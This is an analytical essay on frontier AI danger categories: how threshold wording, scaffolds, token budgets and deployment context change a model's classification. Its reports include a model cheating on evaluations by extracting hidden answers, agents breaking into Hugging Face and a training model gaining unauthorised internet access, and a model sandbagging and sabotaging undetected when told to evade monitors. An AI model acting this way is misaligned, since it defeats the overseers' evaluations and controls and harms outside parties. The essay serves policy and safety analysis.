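Nearly all these thresholds describe a relation between a model, an actor and a state of the world. A claim that a model has crossed one can therefore become false even if the model stays the same, just as a ladder that is long enough to get over a wall becomes too short if someone builds a higher wall.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline doesn't become more demanding as its models improve, because OpenAI compares each new model with the same 2021 tools. The term "hardened", however, has no date attached. If owners of important systems strengthen them over the next two years, a system that seemed hardened in 2026 might look poorly protected in 2028. A model that could break into many hardened systems in 2026 might then no longer fit the Critical description, even though neither the model nor OpenAI's wording had changed. The wording permits this change in classification,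 but whether companies should allow it is a separate question.

Google's baseline excludes generative AI but doesn't name a year, so it rises when search engines, laboratory kits or textbooks improve, but not when chatbots do. "Historical rates" of AI progress can also shift. After several years of faster progress, an assessor could count those years as historical, which would make a further acceleration look smaller.

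Even a dated baseline specifies only one side of the comparison. In 2028, a novice who uses a model will also have the laboratory equipment of 2028. An assessor who compares this novice with one limited to the tools of 2021 credits the model with everything invented in between. Giving both novices the same equipment would isolate the model's contribution. The word "counterfactual" suggests that the equipment should be the same, but OpenAI's wording doesn't make this explicit.

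### Where competent assessors could disagree

Two experts could disagree about whether a model is Critical even if they had the same test results. For example, a hypothetical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in 12 of 40 well-maintained systems, but need a person to restart it twice. One expert might call this Critical because 12 systems are many and restarting a program is not intervention in the attack. The other might object that the model failed on most of the systems and could not finish without a person. They might also disagree about whether "well-maintained" systems count as "hardened". They could not settle what OpenAI meant by "many" by testing the model on more systems.

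The weapons thresholds have similar gaps. If a model raises novices' chance of completing a difficult laboratory procedure from 10% to 20%, one assessor could call the help "meaningful" because it doubles their success rate. Another could say that the model has not enabled novices to make anything, since four out of five still fail.

Vague wording of this kind is common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These totals also cover governance and safeguards, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean a company's thresholds are vague. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds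 often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

OpenAI's figures for severe harm address part of this criticism, but they don't set the probability at which OpenAI considers such harm unacceptable. The study came out before the current Anthropic and Google texts. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 is fairly concrete, while Google still relies on both "severe" and "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement, and it measured whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so greater precision seems possible now.

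Developers can make their thresholds more precise by using test scores. METR notes that xAI and Magic, two smaller developers in its comparison, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Assessors would rarely disagree about whether a model had scored above 50%, but they could still disagree about whether that score indicated a danger. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young. Anthropic likewise says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

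Anthropic has found its own wording hard to apply. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it revised the current threshold for automated research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize". Google's wording leaves similar room for interpretation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticises Google's continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

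## Can a model's capability be measured apart from its tools and settings?

A model's measured capability depends on how the test is set up, even when a danger threshold is precisely worded. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one scaffold and 99.9% on the same games with another. The model's weights were the same both times. If a danger category depends on capability, someone has to decide which kind of score describes the model.

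### What it means to say that a model "can" do something

Philosophers have long debated what it is for a person to have an ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply that debate to AI. Roughly, they propose that a model can do a task if "trying" would reliably lead to success. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which the model reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. These conditions include the prompt, the filters and the rest of the scaffold, while the model itself is only the trained network.

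Their running example is a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He still has this ability in a badly lit room, even if he makes mistakes there, so failure in poor conditions doesn't show that he lacks it. Success doesn't prove he has it either, because he might have seen the vases before and memorised which were fakes, just as a model might have seen the answers to a test during training.

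A model can "try" to do a task without having intentions. Testers can check whether it is trying by changing the question. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 should answer 58 if 23 becomes 24, and still answer 57 if the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model told to answer 57 to everything would get the original sum right but fail when 23 becomes 24.

On this account, refusal is different from inability. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it try less often, but usually leaves it just as likely to succeed when it does try. A filter that blocked every harmful output would also leave the ability in place, just as a vase in bubble wrap is still breakable. Harding and Sharadin would say that the model keeps its generic ability but lacks a "deployment-specific" one. When a developer classifies a model as a whole, as OpenAI did with Astra, it is classifying the generic ability.

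Harding and Sharadin's account is less helpful about where to draw the line between a model and its conditions. They call that choice largely conventional, and they think an especially complex scaffold may be better seen as creating a new model. They also leave to other work what people can do by using a model. That is a large omission for danger categories, because many thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help, and a model that could not make a weapon by itself might still enable a novice to make one.

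*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any hypothetical set of tools and opportunities. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the tools it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with tools it can get for itself. For example, a model that cannot add six-digit numbers could do so if it can find a calculator on the web. Reachable capabilities do not include what a model might learn from further training, which would increase its absolute capabilities.

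These terms make it easier to say what a test has measured, but they don't settle whether scaffolding is part of the system. Sharkey and colleagues treat it as part of the system in one passage and as one of the opportunities available to the system in another. A better scaffold increases a system's absolute capabilities only if scaffolding is part of the system. The difference matters in one of their examples, where a model cannot carry out cyberattacks until someone puts documentation for attack software into its prompt.

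Writers use "capability" in different ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines it as what a system can do when optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses it for the actions a system can carry out with the tools it actually has. Disconnecting a model from the internet would reduce its capabilities in the second sense but not in the first.

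### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and using fewer actions relative to people earns a higher score. ARC Prize's standard scaffold is deliberately minimal and the same for every developer's models. It lets the model select notes to carry forward. Another scaffold uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories into summaries.

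| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, changing the scaffold raised the score by 36 points. It also cut the run's cost from about $26,000 to $17,000, so the higher score did not come from spending more.

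On Harding and Sharadin's account, the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do, because a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. The scaffold seems to have supplied memory rather than solutions. But ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the minimal scaffold as well, because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, ignored the difference between scaffolds when they compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard scaffold, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

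These results show that a tester who used only the standard scaffold could have badly underestimated the same model. But puzzle games don't test danger, and a scaffold may not change a model's ability to help with weapons by as much.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The result can also depend on how testers score what the model does. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

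Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with this scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
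|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's method, which throws out any output not directed at the task. Stealing the answer doesn't show whether a model can do the work. But discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

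These were ordinary software tasks, so a long time horizon is not itself a danger, but it is relevant to thresholds for automated AI research. METR judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The cheating may also be evidence of hacking ability, because finding bugs in a test environment and extracting hidden code have something in common with hacking, even if they are worthless as evidence of ordinary programming ability.

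### Computing budgets in cyber tests

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are much closer to the dangers the categories are meant to cover. Models attempt hacking challenges that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Each attempt has a token budget, which limits how long the model can read, reason and act before the test stops.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models far larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

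AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. This is a gain of between five and six percentage points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The first doubling would take 2 million extra tokens, but doubling again from 50 million would take another 50 million. AISI points out that an increase in success rate of this size could take a model across a capability threshold. The extra tokens need not be expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

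*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Outside cybersecurity, the gains varied. Raising the token budget well above its usual level added about 12 percentage points on average, both on a set of hard mathematics problems and on a set of expert-knowledge questions. But nearly doubling an already large budget on a set of software engineering tasks added only 0.3 points, and scores on a set of medical questions levelled off within a small budget.

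AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model can run an exploit it has written to see whether it works, but it gets no such feedback on written advice that nobody tries out. The amount of computing needed to test whether a model has crossed a threshold may therefore differ between dangers, although none of these studies tested help with biological weapons.

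Newer models also gained more from larger token budgets. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this length rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The 14-hour estimate should be treated with some caution because it exceeds the 12 hours that AISI had earlier given for the longest task in the suite. But if the pattern is right, tests with a small fixed budget most underestimate the newest models, which are the ones developers most need to classify.

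### Why developers test near the maximum

Testers usually handle this problem by trying to get as much out of the model as a determined adversary could. They remove or bypass its refusals and give it their best scaffold and plenty of computing time. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol as well as the final one, presumably so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Testers treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone else might find a better method.

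The reasoning can be put as a definition:

**capability at a given level of effort = the best success rate in any setting that someone could arrange with that effort**

Testers can only try some of a model's possible settings. If their best result is a 30% success rate, the model's capability is at least 30%. Trying more settings can raise that minimum but can't lower it.

Basing a category on a model's maximum capability makes the category more stable, because that maximum stays the same when a company adds a filter to one of its products or gives the model fewer tools in that product.

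Defining capability relative to a level of effort also gives a sensible answer to a case that troubles Harding and Sharadin's account. Suppose training worked so well that nobody could ever get a model to attempt a harmful task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say the training had removed the ability. If no setting within an adversary's means can produce the behaviour, the capability at that level of effort is zero.

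### Where the lower bound fails

A lower bound can show that a model is over a threshold, but not that it is under one. If the threshold is a 50% success rate and the best result is 30%, the model might still be over it. If scores at different budgets show the success rate leveling off well before the budget runs out, a larger budget probably won't change the conclusion, though a different scaffold might.

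Testers can miss a better setting even when it already exists. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model. The official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest parts of long histories. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, as it already did in its own products. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later tested Astra with similar features and also found a large effect.

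Scaffolds also improve after a model's release, and computing gets cheaper. The old test result remains a valid lower bound on what people can do with the model, but it becomes a worse estimate. Even if a developer tests a model thoroughly and classifies it correctly in January, the classification could be wrong by December.

Some scores overstate what a model can do, so they aren't lower bounds. If Sol's stolen answers count as successes, its time horizon of over 270 hours may be far above its real ability. Memorised answers can cause the same problem. A subtler problem is giving a model credit if any of its submissions is correct, as McFadyen and colleagues did in their main analysis. In their cyber tests, the model was also told when it had succeeded. Outside cybersecurity, scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. An attacker who can see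 whether an exploit works gets much the same help as the models in the cyber tests, but someone following a model's instructions for a dangerous experiment may not know which of several answers to trust.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested, so even a test with a generous budget and an excellent scaffold could miss what they would do outside it.

Finally, a strong enough scaffold can make it unclear whose ability the test measured. At the extreme, a tester could write the solution into the prompt and the model could repeat it. Harding and Sharadin would exclude that result because the model was copying rather than solving the problem. A scaffold that supplies half the solution is harder to judge. AISI ran different models with the same type of scaffold and found that newer models made better use of large budgets, which suggests that the model matters.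 However, AISI could not say precisely how much of the result came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

### A maximum needs a stated effort

An absolute maximum would be useless for classification because it sets no limit on effort. A program that picks characters at random would produce working attack code if it ran for long enough and someone could recognise the code when it appeared. Harding and Sharadin exclude such programs by requiring reliable success, but accept that the reliability needed depends on the task. For some harms, a low success rate is enough. If a run costs $10 and works 5% of the time, an attacker who can keep trying pays an average of $200 per success.

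A single score is too little information because it describes only one setting. A range is better if it shows how performance changes with effort, as AISI's curves do. Sol's range from 11.3 to over 270 hours instead mostly reflects disagreement about what counts as success, which more computing time would not resolve.

For a danger category, "capability" is best understood as the most a model can do with a stated level of effort. That effort should match the threat model and cover money, skill, time, tools and any further training. Harding and Sharadin treat a further-trained model as a new one, but they think that if a little training brings out an ability, the original model probably had it already. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to draw out by the amount of computing that training needs. A threshold could also set a limit on that amount.

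The right effort for a test can exceed what the named actor could manage alone. A novice who cannot build a good scaffold may still be able to download one that an expert has published. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a team that might have millions of dollars, so a test costing $10 a run could use far less than such a team could afford.

Stating how much effort testers may use would also make vague thresholds easier to apply. For the earlier hypothetical model, which broke into 12 of 40 well-maintained systems but needed two restarts, the developer could have specified in advance that testers may spend up to $1,000 per system, use the best scaffold they know of and restart the model twice. Assessors could still disagree about whether 12 systems are "many", but not about whether the restarts disqualify the result. The developer would need to repeat the test when better scaffolds appeared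 or computing became much cheaper, even if it had not changed the model.

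## Can the same model be in different danger categories in different deployments?

When a developer tests a model with a stated amount of effort, the model gets one danger category, however many products the developer later builds on it. Some critics think the model is the wrong thing to classify, because whether anyone gets hurt depends on who uses it and for what.

### The argument that safety is not in the model

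Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, claim that nobody can even ask a meaningful safety question about a model, with a few exceptions, before specifying a context. They are mainly concerned with misuse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output is harmful often depends on facts outside it. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malice is in the page it links to.
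2. The person misusing the model decides what to tell it, and can leave those facts out.
3. Without those facts, the model has to treat the harmful request and its innocent twin alike.
4. Refusing both would cost too much. A model that could never help with phishing would have to stop writing emails.
5. Developers therefore can't prevent misuse mainly by changing the model. Most of the defence has to be elsewhere, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

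They apply the same reasoning to biology and disinformation. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, and a propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards.

None of these steps is about what a model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to find out whether models could automate a whole cyberattack, from gathering information on social media to hiding the traces, so that defenders get early warning. Someone could accept the entire argument and still put Astra in the Critical category, but they couldn't treat a low category or a high refusal rate as proof that a model is safe.

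The second and fourth steps are also weaker than they look. An agent that breaks into a network has access to the network itself, even if its user lies about having permission, whereas a model that writes an email has only the request. Developers can also supply some of the missing context. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

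The downside of refusing varies by subject. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many developers block all nude images because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented, and they consider this a worthwhile tradeoff. They also make an exception for material that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

Cullen O'Keefe replied within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding system or the deployment, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on models useless. O'Keefe differs from them over where a developer should look first.

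The best support for O'Keefe's side comes from cases where the developer removes an ability instead of training the model to withhold it. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that "capability control" should be a separate goal from alignment. Capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get around them, whereas alignment often depends on context and preferences. One of their methods works on the training data. If a developer kept virology out of that data and the model never learned it, a user would gain nothing by hiding his purpose, so step three would no longer matter. But legitimate virologists would also lose the model's help, so the drawback in step four would remain.

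### Safety engineering starts from a known use

Engineers in older industries would mostly side with Narayanan and Kapoor. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the two traditions. "Downstream" safety assesses a product in its operating context, while "upstream" safety, which AI developers practise, assesses a model's general abilities before anyone knows how it will be used.

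Their example of the downstream approach is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, maintenance staff are likely to be most at risk, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. An engineer who knew only the robot's strength and speed could not choose between these measures.

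Engineers do sometimes assess a component separately from its use. A car industry standard uses the term "safety element out of context" for such a component. But McDermid and colleagues report from experience that such assessments are difficult. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for vehicles, which a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in other combinations. Analysing all the arrangements was more complicated than analysing one actual car.

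A general AI model has far more possible uses than a motor. This supports the downstream view that risk depends on application, but it also explains why developers don't simply adopt downstream methods, since nobody can write a safety case for every use of ChatGPT. With capability categories, developers only have to assess whether the model could do a particular dangerous thing at all. If it could, that is a reason for caution in every deployment, though it isn't enough to determine the right precautions for any of them.

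### One model with several sets of permissions

Anthropic has released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. The two releases must be in the same category if categories describe what the model can do when testers bypass its safeguards, but they could be in different ones if categories describe what a customer can get from it. Anthropic's terms can describe both kinds of category, since "ASL" now refers only to safeguards.

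OpenAI has published a danger category for each of its cyber models, so they provide a more detailed test. In August 2026, it offered vetted security workers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model related to GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports how often each model responded to requests for advanced cyber work, such as building chains of exploits. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI rated both models High. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised searches for security flaws, and rated it Critical (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

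| Version | Who can use it | Advanced cyber work | Cyber category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | The public | Responded to 1.5% of requests | High |
| **Sol through Daybreak Blue** | Approved defenders | Responded to 2% | High |
| **GPT-5.6-Cyber** | Approved customers of Daybreak Red, for offensive-style testing | Responded to 95% | High |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | The public | Restricted | Critical |
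| **Astra through Daybreak Blue** | Approved defenders | Freer; OpenAI's published cyber results describe this version | Critical |
| **GPT-6 Cyber** | At first, a select group within Daybreak Red | Trained for it | Critical |

GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to about 60 times as many of these requests as Sol did, yet it has the same category. For OpenAI's purposes this makes sense. Sol gave way far more often in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so classifying it by its 1.5% response rate would have made it look much less dangerous than it was. (The two sets of requests differ, and OpenAI's classifiers may catch some of what the model lets through.)

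A customer or a regulator, though, can't tell much about what a product will do from the category alone. Even the name of an access programme can be misleading. Sol's response rate rose by only half a percentage point under Daybreak Blue, and a defender approved for it in August might have expected a much more helpful model.

GPT-6 Cyber is a harder case because it differs from Astra in more than how often it refuses. OpenAI trained it further and claims that it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Irregular, the security company, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps.

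OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber separately, but Critical is the highest category, so even a version clearly more capable than Astra would have received the same rating. The two versions do have different access rules. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI released Astra to ordinary ChatGPT users but limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must also come from approved networks.

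Other developers are also starting to vary access by user. Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and in October Anthropic reorganised its programme for verified cyber users into three tiers. These tiers partly solve the problem Narayanan and Kapoor raised, that a model can't distinguish an attacker's request for an exploit from a defender's. The company checks who is asking and gives defenders a different version of the model.

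The solution has a drawback for people who fall between tiers. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

### Use inside the company

Using a model only internally, where no customer can reach it, can be riskier than releasing it to customers if the danger is that the model will act without authorisation. The low estimate for vetted testers in the hospital example doesn't account for this danger, because it covered only deliberate misuse.

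In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, from inside OpenAI's test environments. They were pursuing an assigned task, and no outside customer had asked them to attack anyone. The Vanguard USA identifies them as models from the 5.6 series, whose released versions OpenAI rated High. But OpenAI's framework explicitly requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. This requirement therefore did not cover the kind of model or the setting involved in one of the clearest cases of actual harm.

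In another incident on 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the system that translates internet names into addresses and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the company's November account.

To protect the research stage, OpenAI now keeps training environments off the live internet and has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. When staff start using a model for their own work, it may gain access to the wider internet and to the company's internal messages, code and infrastructure. The risk rises at that point, even though the model's abilities are the same and the public cannot use it.

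OpenAI now also requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before they move from research to internal use, and it monitors their reasoning and actions afterwards. But in tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these were adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Still, if a company considers internal use acceptable because it monitors the model closely, it needs to know how much the model can hide.

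Developers normally classify a model and then decide where to deploy it. Internal use also changes this order, because a model in training already runs code and uses tools before anyone has finished testing it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). That requirement would apply whatever the model's category.

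Outsiders can't assess this kind of risk by questioning a model through its public interface. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would examine the model's alignment, what permissions the company's internal agents have, and how well the company monitors those agents. Two companies with equally capable models in the same category could then receive very different reports.

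### Public weights leave only the widest context

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose how the model is deployed. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the developer of a hosted model can do after release: monitor and limit use, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with copies that people have downloaded.

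Removing a model's trained refusals can be cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight Meta model. Other researchers removed protections from a closed model through the service that lets customers train their own versions. The provider can detect that kind of attack and cut off the customer, but nobody can do this once the weights are on someone else's computer.

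When a model's weights are public, testing the published model doesn't settle the danger category of the versions people will make from it. They may train it further, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, then publish the result for others to change again. Before release, the developer has to assess what the most dangerous version within a plausible attacker's reach could do. There is almost no distinction between what a public-weight model can do in general and what it can do in a given deployment, because someone can create nearly any deployment.

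OpenAI tried to answer that question in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a well-equipped attacker would. For biology, they trained it on tasks relevant to creating threats, using web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges, using tools. The resulting versions still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was below High in both areas. In biology, they did slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI judged that it could publish the weights.

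It was right to classify the altered model, since it stood in for what others might build. Like any attempt to draw out a model's abilities, though, the test gave only a lower bound, and it reflected the training methods and tools of 2025. If better methods later bring an old model over a threshold, the developer can change its category, but it can restrict access only if it hosts the model and hasn't published the weights. A developer publishing weights therefore has reason to leave a larger margin below the threshold than it would for a hosted model.

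Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about openness. They reason that if most defences have to be outside the model anyway, open and closed releases might not differ much in safety. They accept that a closed model lets its developer monitor requests and identify misuse afterwards, which they consider far easier than building safety into the model. That advantage has become more important as developers have come to rely on verified users and account monitoring, because they can't run a programme like Daybreak for weights that anyone can download.

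### Schemes that put context into the category

Some proposals build context into the classification. The framework that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Shanghai AI Laboratory published in 2025 analyses each danger by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. The results place a model in one of three zones. Models in the green zone can be deployed routinely with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone require stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For models in the red zone, the framework calls for suspending development, deployment or both.

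Under this approach, a model that is good at finding security flaws could be green in a chat window without tools and yellow as an agent on a company's network. McDermid and colleagues think about the robot in a similar way. But the zone is only as reliable as the description of the environment. A customer who connects the chat model to a network changes its zone, perhaps without telling the developer.

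Toh and Jain's proposal deals with this by letting context count in only one direction. It has three tiers: open systems for learning, partly controlled systems for research and development, and frontier systems that only vetted organisations can use, with records of who did what. An assessor rates a system on four scales and takes the highest result:

**tier = the highest of (tier for capability, tier for autonomy, tier for field of use, tier for declared purpose)**

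Suppose a model's capability puts it in Tier 2. It would stay there if deployed as a general research assistant. If an electricity company let it control part of the grid, the field of use would move it to Tier 3. Letting it operate for long periods with authority to act on its own would also move it to Tier 3. But a developer could not move a Tier 3 model to Tier 1 by calling it a homework helper, because a model's declared purpose can't lower the tier set by its capability.

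This rule is harder to exploit than case-by-case judgement, since a developer gains nothing by describing the deployment as harmless. But a carefully restricted product may get no credit for its restrictions. Astra would presumably belong in Tier 3, so only vetted organisations could have it, and OpenAI's release of a limited version to the public would break the rules. Under Toh and Jain's scheme, good safeguards improve the conditions of access within a tier, but they don't move a frontier model to a lower one.

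Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify tiers. That would take the decision away from the company selling the model. Those bodies could have many decisions to make, because each new use in a sensitive field could require a separate decision.

### A category for the model, a verdict for each deployment

The obvious compromise is to classify the model by capability and judge risk separately for each deployment. OpenAI already does roughly this. According to its 2025 framework update, one report covers whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, another covers its safeguards, and a group of senior staff reviews both before advising on release. This keeps the category stable and comparable, while the risk judgment can depend on who gets access and on what terms.

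This arrangement is better than either alternative alone when the concern is malicious use of a hosted product, because the category still accounts for the possibility that the model is stolen or fails to refuse a harmful request. It is harder to apply when the harm can't be clearly attributed to one deployment.

Several deployments of a model can each be correctly judged acceptable and still add up to too much risk. The regulator in the hospital example allows $100 million of expected harm a year from any one model, and the guarded public version accounts for $40 million. If the developer put the same model into three such products, each attracting its own 100 attempts a year, every product would pass on its own, but together they would exceed the limit by $20 million. A user can also get one harmless-looking part of a plan from each deployment and combine the parts. Someone therefore has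 to assess the model's total effect as well as each product's.

A model's tendency to exceed its instructions isn't a capability, but it does go with the model into every deployment. OpenAI tested this tendency by giving its cyber models a difficult assignment surrounded by easy targets that they were not supposed to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber, which is in the higher danger category, did so in 0.07%, making it almost 80 times less likely to stray. These are OpenAI's own tests, but if they are even roughly right, a developer needs to record this tendency separately from capability and check it again whenever it trains the model further.

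The compromise also assumes that a threshold depends only on what a model can do, but Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how the model is used. Anthropic could split the threshold, assessing the model for its capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and each deployment for heavy reliance on the model and access to sensitive assets. It would then have to reassess the deployment every time staff gave the model a new permission, including permissions customers would never see.

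## Should a category change when rival models or defences change?

A developer decides which permissions its model gets, but it does not control what others do. A rival may release an equally capable model, criminals may learn to use the developer's model better, and the organisations they attack may fix weaknesses in their systems. Any of these can change how much harm the model does, or how much of that harm the developer could prevent, even if the model's weights do not change.

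In the hospital example, criminals succeeded in 1% of attempts without the model and in 3% with its unrestricted help, so the model added two percentage points. If criminals share better ways of prompting it, the 3% might rise to 4%. If hospitals fix the flaws it is good at exploiting, the 3% might fall to 2%. If another company releases a model that raises the 1% to 2.5%, the first model adds only half a point. The developer's threshold was more than half a point, so the first model no longer meets it. The model looks safer only because criminals now have an alternative, and hospitals are in more danger than before.

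### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what already exists. A model's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen is weak evidence of marginal risk if a library book explains it equally well. The term became prominent in the dispute over whether companies should publish model weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to take six steps: identify the threat, describe the risk without open models, describe the existing defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

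This is the right way to decide whether a restriction is worth having, since a restriction that changes nothing only burdens honest users. But comparing a model with a library book is different from comparing it with last month's chatbot, because AI companies release the chatbots and improve them every few months.

Comparing AI models with one another can also leave no company responsible for the risk they create together. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully claim that its own adds nothing, because criminals could use the other. Together, though, they have raised the criminals' chance of success from 1% to 3%. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But neither model's risk was unavoidable if both companies would have held back under a common rule.

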